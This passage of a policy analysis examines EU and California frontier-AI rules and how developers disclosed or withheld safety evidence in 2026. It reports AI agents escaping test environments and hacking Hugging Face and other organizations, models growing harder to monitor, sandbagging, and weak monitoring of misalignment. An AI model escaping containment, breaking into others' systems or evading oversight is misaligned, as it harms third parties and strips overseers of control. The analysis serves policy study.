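A signatory may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. SB 53 has no such rule. The code's rule resembles SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, except that each company writes its own standard and defends it to the regulator.

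Inconclusive tests count against release, because the developer has to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. The code does not specify the size of the margin, so the decision can depend on an assumption the developer chooses. Suppose a developer treats a 2.8-fold uplift as the most it can accept, as Anthropic did in early 2025, and measures a 2.1-fold uplift. If it assumes that more skilled users could raise the figure by 30%, the adjusted uplift is 2.7 and the model passes, but if it assumes 40%, the adjusted uplift is 2.9 and the model fails.

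Outside evaluators are one check on such choices. A signatory must have its model tested by qualified outsiders who are financially and operationally independent of the company. Under the code, they should get enough time, at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is far longer than METR had with o1-preview. They should also get suitable access, which can include a version of the model with few or no safeguards.

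A developer can skip outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model can be one released before the code existed, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is the weaker of the two exceptions, because the reference model may never have gone through the full assessment.

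### Proportionality and precaution

The chapter opens with recitals, statements of principle that guide its interpretation, and two of them bear on the evidence dilemma. Recital (c) makes the degree of scrutiny, and especially the detail of documents and reports, "proportionate to the systemic risks at the relevant points along the entire model lifecycle". Taken alone this is circular, since a developer cannot know how much scrutiny a risk deserves before examining it. To deal with this, the code has developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training, and look more closely if the results give them reason to. They must do a full assessment before release in any case.

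Recital (g) covers the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established how likely it is. The recital gives the principle an important role where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". It applies the principle narrowly, stating that developers should take current trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks. This widens the search for risks. It does not by itself require anyone to assume the worst or hold a model back, although the safety margin has some of that effect.

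Newsom had wanted to see where capabilities were heading before he would accept a law like SB 1047, whereas the code uses projections of future capabilities as a reason to start testing. For severe and unprecedented harms, the code's use of projections is better because, as in the illustrative calculation, a test can be worth its cost even when the danger seems too unlikely to justify a restriction. A rule that requires testing for a speculative risk can therefore satisfy both recitals if the test is cheap and informative enough.

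### Where the four risks came from

The four compulsory risks overlap with the dangers that developers warned about in the spring of 2025, but the chapter contains no direct evidence that those warnings produced the list. Its stated basis for the list is general considerations about systemic risk and "international approaches", for which it refers to recital 110 of the AI Act. That recital dates from 2024 and already mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, problems of control, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. Some of its language reappears in the code, such as the concern about lower barriers to entry for weapons.

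The public statements of the experts who led the drafting do not fill the gap. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, they describe their work on it as mainly streamlining, clarifying and adding essential details. Their statement on the final chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives o3 and Claude 4 Opus as examples of the models covered. Both were among the models behind the spring warnings, but the statement offers no test result as a reason for the list.

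Evaluations may still have influenced the code indirectly. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups while also leading the International AI Safety Report, so he knew the evidence well. Evaluators' findings probably shaped the rules on testing, which address sandbagging and tests that understate a model's abilities, more than they shaped the list of risks.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

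The most important document under the code is the model report, which a developer must send to the AI Office by the time it releases a model. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. Developers must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models.

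The developer's report must include all relevant test results and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the developer can't pick flattering ones. The AI Office can also ask for more samples. The developer may redact the report only where national security laws require it. This exception could matter for American companies whose models the US government has tested on classified subjects.

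The duty to publish is much weaker. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish a report on a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model.

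| Evidence | What the AI Office gets | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text within five business days of the company's approval | A summary, where necessary |
| Capability evaluations | All relevant results, the methods and random samples | A high-level description of the risk assessment, where necessary |
| Outside evaluation | Available reports, and the time, access and resources the evaluators had | No specific requirement |
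| Safeguards | A description of each safeguard and its limits | A high-level description, where necessary |
| Plans for the model | How the company intends to develop it over the next six months | Nothing |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

Outsiders can get evidence one other way, by testing the model themselves. After release, a signatory must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluations could produce better public evidence than the companies' summaries, but only after the model is on the market.

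The code does not provide for sending model reports to the European Parliament. EU law requires the AI Office to protect confidential information, so legislators depend largely on what the office, the companies or outside evaluators choose to tell them. A member of the Parliament trying to judge whether the rules are strict enough may have little more information than the public.

### Who signed, and what critics say

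The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model the article covers.

Meta's complaint is partly about the burden. The code goes beyond what developers had promised voluntarily, notably in the unredacted reports and regular updates. But the safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls a "small number" of providers, and smaller companies can give less detail. For a company that already tests its models against thresholds, much of the extra work is writing up the results and sending them to the regulator.

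The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Many duties depend on the word "appropriate", and the code defines the "state of the art" as something beyond best practice, so a company cannot be sure it has done enough. Lofgren had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds. The alternative is to write specific tests and scores into the rules, but these would quickly become outdated. A code that had made OpenAI's written biology tests compulsory in 2025 would already need rewriting, since the company is considering retiring two of them. Still, until the AI Office says how it interprets the vague terms, companies have a great deal of discretion over how to apply them.

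A third objection is that the system depends on companies testing their own models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about their models, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

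The law lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how companies must give them access. But The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. They would have trouble repeating the tests behind every model report, so the office will have to rely on random samples and outside evaluators for much of the checking.

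Companies can be franker in a confidential report, and publishing some details would help attackers. These are reasonable grounds for withholding particular methods and results, but they don't explain why a company should decide whether publishing even a summary is "necessary".

### A year of duties without full powers

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year after 2 August 2025. It also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not fully implement the code immediately. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

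Until it had its full powers, the Commission planned to rely on alerts about dangerous models from a Scientific Panel of independent experts, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. The panel can send an alert by a simple majority, which may lead to a request for information, an evaluation or a decision to classify a model as a systemic risk. But at the end of July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) said the panel had only recently held its first meeting. The panel was therefore probably not yet working in February 2026, when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Although the EU had legislated early, no one could yet enforce the law when this evidence of danger arrived.

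Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

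The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology had warned in Euronews (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should not concentrate on hacking and loss of control alone. The first cases nonetheless arose from two news stories that made headlines. Her concern is reasonable because a dramatic incident is much easier to notice than gradual manipulation, which the code also requires companies to assess.

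### The planned investigations and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

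On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no change two days later. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

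Whether the law applies at all is disputed. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to count an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

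The Commission, for its part, can point to Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would be stronger if the agents ran on models already on sale in the EU than if they ran on an unreleased model, because the companies would already have owed these duties for the models on sale. Tech Policy Press quotes a trade body for small technology firms as saying that the first intrusion happened days before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI might also argue that a fine would be retroactive.

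An anonymous Commission official took a middle position. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official told Euronews, but the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

That position would let the Commission punish an escape. But if it had evidence that a developer was testing a dangerous agent in an insecure environment, it might have to wait for the agent to escape before acting, and the EU would be back to waiting for harm. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that an agent had compromised another company's systems and "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

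## 2026: What the first year of state disclosure laws produced

SB 53, California's disclosure law, had been in force for almost seven months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the breach did not meet the law's threshold for an incident report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Like Europeans, Californians and their lawmakers found out because OpenAI chose to tell them.

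Lawmakers passed SB 53 largely to get evidence for later decisions. Its first year is therefore the best test so far of whether an evidence-generating rule works. To succeed, the law must reveal evidence that is new to lawmakers, and they must use it.

### Three similar laws, one of them tested

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

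California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to have safety plans, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but these duties start only in January 2027. The Illinois bill passed with almost no opposition in 2026, despite President Trump's hostility to state AI laws. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press (Fortune, 2026).

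Nearly all the experience with these laws so far therefore comes from California. New York's shorter deadline may matter less than it seems to, because it applies only to events that meet the definition of an incident.

### What companies published

Companies can meet SB 53's reporting duty with a system card, so it is hard to tell how much the law has added to what the leading companies publish. OpenAI's card for o1 already contained test scores and outsiders' findings in September 2024, a year before Newsom signed SB 53. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 is far more detailed about biology, with a threshold and an adjusted score for each written test, but OpenAI might well have published it without the law. A company that had published little before the law would be a better test of its effect.

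The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Before 2026, the main risk in breaking one was embarrassment. The law also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

One dispute shows how hard it may be to enforce the change. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

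So the dispute was over what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence. Under SB 53, a company takes on more legal risk by making precise promises, because violations of vague ones are harder to catch. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which provide lawmakers with less of the evidence the law was meant to generate. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, so an outside group that finds a discrepancy can publicize it but cannot take it to court.

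### Why the July hacks did not count

Under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so that clause doesn't cover an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone. The clause on models that deceive their developers might apply, depending on how the agent escaped, but the developer first judges whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because the definition mostly describes the harms the law exists to prevent, it leaves out many of the near misses that would warn of them.

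Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047. He has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have covered an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, even if nobody was injured. The July breach would probably have met that test if the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them. But this supports only SB 1047's definition of an incident, which a legislature could have adopted without the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

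*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these triggered the law either. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining such incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information.

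That definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It includes conduct that "could" do damage, so it would also cover some near misses. But it requires a third party, which would exclude an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring and did nothing else. It also seems to exclude sabotage that destroys a system without exposing any data. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models getting around internal controls, which would address some of this, but a duty to have protections does not include a duty to report their failure. The proposal would add little burden for OpenAI, which had already disclosed its own breach, and would require the same disclosure from rivals that might otherwise have withheld it. It is still a good proposal, for much the same reason that Anthropic's support for SB 53 was reasonable in 2025.

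### What lawmakers will receive in January 2027

Developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot count them by requesting copies. The first regular account to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027, with another due every year after that, according to the official listing, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires two other documents on the same schedule.

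| Document | Who writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident summary | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed |
| Whistleblower summary | Attorney General | Anonymized, aggregated information on reports from protected employees |
| Advice on definitions | Department of Technology | Whether and how to change which models and developers the law covers |

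A low number in either summary would be hard to interpret. The incident count could be low because models behaved well or because the definition of an incident excludes most of what went wrong. The number of whistleblower reports depends on how many people the law protects, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed that group and weakened its members' protections.

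SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature individual incident reports, which would be more useful than a total. But the office is not required to send them, and legislators may not think to ask for a report they do not know exists.

### Whether aggregates can support a capability-based rule

Aggregate data can justify a cheap rule for everyone more easily than an expensive rule for a few. Suppose exactly one of ten frontier models is dangerous. As in the earlier illustrative calculation, that model would cause an expected loss of 100, and a rule would halve the loss. If lawmakers don't know which model is dangerous, they must apply the rule to all ten or to none. The table shows the rule's net benefit at different costs per model.

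| Cost of the rule per model | Applied to all ten | Applied only to the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 49 |
| 4 | 10 | 46 |
| 10 | −50 | 40 |

The blanket rule stops being worthwhile at a cost of 5 per model. A duty to keep better records might cost 1, and at that cost the aggregate figure is nearly as useful to lawmakers as the name of the dangerous model. Holding back a release might cost 10, and at that cost the blanket rule does more harm than good. Lawmakers who cannot tell the models apart should then pass nothing, which loses them a net benefit of 40 that they could have had with better information.

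Lawmakers can get around this problem without learning any names by writing a rule for any model that reaches a certain result on a certain test. To write it, they need to know which results tend to precede incidents. An anonymous finding that most of the models involved in incidents had passed a particular hacking test, while most other models had failed it, would support such a rule.

SB 53's incident reports are unlikely to produce that finding. According to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack, the state's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form does not have to ask how the model had scored on the developer's own tests, whether the developer thought the model had reached a threshold or which safeguards were on. If it omits those questions,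 the Office of Emergency Services will have no answers to aggregate. These look like minimum requirements, so the office could probably ask for more, and adding those three questions would be more useful for a future capability-based rule than publishing the companies' names.

Hopefully, few incidents will ever meet the current definition, so even a better form would produce too few cases to show a pattern. A wider definition that includes near misses would help with this problem too.

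The Department of Technology's advice could matter more than either summary because it directly addresses who is covered. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with less computing power, so the current fixed threshold may eventually miss models it was meant to catch.

But SB 53 tells the department to consider how early a developer could know that it is covered and how easily outsiders could verify this. Computing power meets both criteria well because a company plans it before training, and its use leaves evidence in hardware and bills. Capability is harder to use because nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained, and afterwards the developer holds most of the evidence. The department's instructions therefore favor computing power even if capability would be the better measure of risk. The EU combines a computing-power threshold with case-by-case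 designation, which would be a sensible compromise.

Changing a definition can also hold up legislation elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state bills with foreign rules and finds that they broadly agree on the outlines of frontier regulation, but not on key definitions and scope. It notes that such details may seem small but have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

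### Is disclosure enough?

The most thorough defense of California's approach is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report presents SB 53 as an answer to the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

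The writers know the law well, but they are also close to it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group that wrote the California Report, the source of the phrase "trust but verify", and now works at Anthropic. Another writer, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Their report discloses both moves.

SB 53 fits the description of "trust" better than the description of "verify". Under the law, the state receives incident reports and confidential summaries, can hear from whistleblowers, and can seek penalties. Wiener dropped annual audits before the bill passed, and the law does not give officials access to models, so an official who doubts a published test result has no simple way to repeat the test.

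Singer and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that California needs to evaluate models better, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also point to early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex is a reason for the state to insist on detailed frameworks.

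Bailey supports disclosure for a different reason. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a strong argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a law that sets a goal and lets an agency revise the tests, or against independent audits, which can change as the models do.

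Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that transparency alone is inadequate. By late 2026 the evidence favored that view. Disclosure suited the tentative findings of 2025, but OpenAI has since said that Astra meets its Critical threshold for hacking. Lawmakers now have to decide what a company must do after such a finding, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the company.

The three positions are partly compatible. Calling a law a starting point implies that something will follow, and Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the final chapter. The main disagreement is over how soon to take the next step and on what evidence.

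### The audit laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent audits of AI. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by Jerry McNerney, has the state's Government Operations Agency oversee "independent verification organizations", which would assess how safe AI systems are. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom's office called the standards the nation's first. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

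SB 53, the disclosure law, took effect in January, and by September the state had moved on to checking what companies disclose. Supporters of evidence-generating rules had hoped for this sequence, but disclosures under SB 53 cannot have inspired SB 813 or AB 1405, because both bills were moving through the Legislature before Newsom signed that law. The Senate Rules Committee (2026) records that SB 813 won its first committee vote, 10 to 0, in April 2025. AB 1405 had a Senate hearing that July, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025).

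Evidence from SB 53 could still have helped them pass, but McNerney cited none in his statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), which heard SB 813 on 1 July. The committee introduced its case for auditing with older examples. An audit had revealed that a booking system run by American Airlines always listed the company's own flights first. Journalists had found that a program used to predict reoffending rated Black defendants as more dangerous than comparable white ones. Outsiders' complaints had led Twitter to confirm that its image-cropping tool favored white faces. These examples show what outside scrutiny can find, but none involves a frontier model or a catastrophic risk.

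For frontier AI, the committee turned to Anthropic. In 2024 the company had wanted to develop third-party testing gradually because the appropriate standards were not obvious. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that once-abstract risks were "clearly here". He called for mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. As in 2025, the committee was relying on what a developer chose to say, but this time in a policy essay rather than a test result.

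Anthropic also proposed that an independent evaluator read a company's unredacted risk report and publish a review, including a judgement on whether the redactions were appropriate. This would fix a weakness in SB 53, which leaves readers of a redacted document with only the company's word that it removed the right things. An evaluator could tell them whether it did without revealing the redacted material.

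California's SB 813 makes this voluntary, and the July version of the bill stated that failing to comply with one of its standards would not by itself make a company liable. Developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. They can still come under pressure if enough of their competitors take part, because customers and officials will start to wonder why a company has refused. There are so few frontier developers that one or two refusals would stand out. But this pressure works only if people pay attention to the audits, and a company under suspicion could still release its model.

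In the same session, the Legislature passed SB 1119, which, according to WilmerHale, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent audits of child safety, but it left audits voluntary for the systems that might contribute to a catastrophe.

When Newsom signed SB 813, McNerney gave two reasons for the law in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He said that it carried out a recommendation of the governor's expert panel, and that people had learned "just this week" that powerful AI systems working with agents posed real threats to humanity. He did not mention any company disclosure required by SB 53.

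### From incidents to new proposals

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, amid alarm over the rogue agents, Newsom issued an executive order reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In it, he told agencies to speed up work on the two audit laws and convened four outside experts to suggest changes to the state's safety rules.

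The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training and development as well as at release. Companies would have to report more incidents and be able to shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but the new proposals go further by letting the state order the shutdown.

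The announcement justifies these powers by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Nick Maduros, who heads the Government Operations Agency, said "recent events" had made more oversight and transparency urgent. Disclosure thus led to proposals for stricter rules in 2026, but SB 53 had not required the disclosures that prompted them. If OpenAI had stayed silent in July, the state would have had no right to a report on the breach, and the case for changing the law would have been much weaker.

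In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He waited for smaller incidents instead, which is better than waiting for a large one but works only if the small ones come first and someone reports them. The proposed cap on self-improving AI, by contrast, is based on a forecast, because the escapes did not demonstrate the danger it addresses. Supporters of SB 1047 had offered Newsom the same kind of evidence.

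Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The first incident summary is due the same month, but under the current definition it does not have to mention the breaches that led to the new proposals.

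## 2026: Developers restrict models and withhold findings

California's new proposals relied on breaches that developers had chosen to make public. That year, developers also kept a powerful model off the market, cut most of the key evidence from an outside assessment, and announced that they had found weaknesses in the cryptography protecting the internet without saying which kind. Some of this secrecy protected the public, but it also left lawmakers with evidence they could not check. One government did not learn for three months that an AI agent had broken into one of its portals.

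### What a company can withhold, and from whom

A company that withholds a model can still publish its test results, so lawmakers may lose little evidence. If it withholds the method, such as the prompts, tools and steps behind a successful attack, readers learn what happened but cannot reproduce it. If it withholds the detailed results, they learn only a conclusion, such as "below the threshold". If it does not disclose a finding at all, lawmakers do not know to ask about it.

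It also matters whom a company withholds a finding from. A company can tell a security agency but not the legislature that oversees the agency, or an outside reviewer but not the public. SB 53's redaction rules apply only to what a company cuts from a document it must publish, so they don't cover a finding that the company was never required to include in one.

### Why secrecy can be justified

A detailed account of a software flaw alerts the software's owner, but attackers can also use it to exploit the flaw. Security researchers therefore usually inform the maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. After publication, attackers can still target users who have not installed the fix.

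Better AI strengthens the case for secrecy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in building attacks that exploit flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. In Anthropic's tests, it often ran code of its choice on a target, even with minimal information about the flaw. An attacker with such a model might need only the product's name and a rough idea of the flaw, so a company that withholds its attack code but names the product may still reveal too much.

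A company that finds a software flaw can withhold the details until the software maker patches it, which may take only weeks. A method for making a virus more dangerous may never have a fix, so a company may have to keep it secret permanently.

The argument for withholding findings applies only to details that would help an attacker. A company's statement that it tested a model for biological risk and could not rule that risk out is of no use to an attacker, so the argument does not justify withholding it. For software and cryptography, the argument also weakens over time as defenders fix the flaws and other people find them.

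### Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted model with published results

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company gave a group of technology and security companies access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument that the industry needed time to prepare.

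Anthropic still published a 244-page system card for the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it was the first Anthropic had issued for a model it was not selling. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, Anthropic also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The UK's AI Security Institute soon published its own test, but Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

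Legislators therefore had an alarming claim that spring, a long document supporting it and a government test that partly confirmed it, but finding out how Anthropic had got its results was much harder. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The sceptic also thought it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

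The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on 11 June. It combined scores from about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were too easy for both models to show a difference.

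Those benchmarks mostly measure the ability to build attacks, and the evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Measuring how much of the increase was due to the model would require giving an older model the same code and budget. The restriction made that comparison difficult for outsiders.

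For hacking, Epoch AI's index comes close to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom asked for in 2024. Epoch AI could build it because developers and the UK institute had published scores even for a model that few people could use. But the review came out nine weeks after the announcement and two days after Anthropic launched a slightly stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5. Lawmakers who wanted to act sooner had to rely mainly on Anthropic and the UK institute. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged them to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The later evidence supports urgent action to patch software faster, whether or not Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws.

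### METR and the evidence the public did not see

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February. It published a redacted version and gave METR a private one.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

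A legislator who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in one of the safeguards, and could not have known whether the missing evidence strengthened or weakened the case for it. After METR's review, the legislator could know that the evidence weakened the case, but not what had gone wrong or how often. Even this disclosure depended on Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

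In November, METR published a second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic used its right to cut material and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

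*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which gave different impressions of this speed-up. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

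The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but many readers would have thought it meant the company was well short of doubling its speed. The difference matters to anyone deciding how soon to limit automated AI research, as California's advisers proposed that month. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

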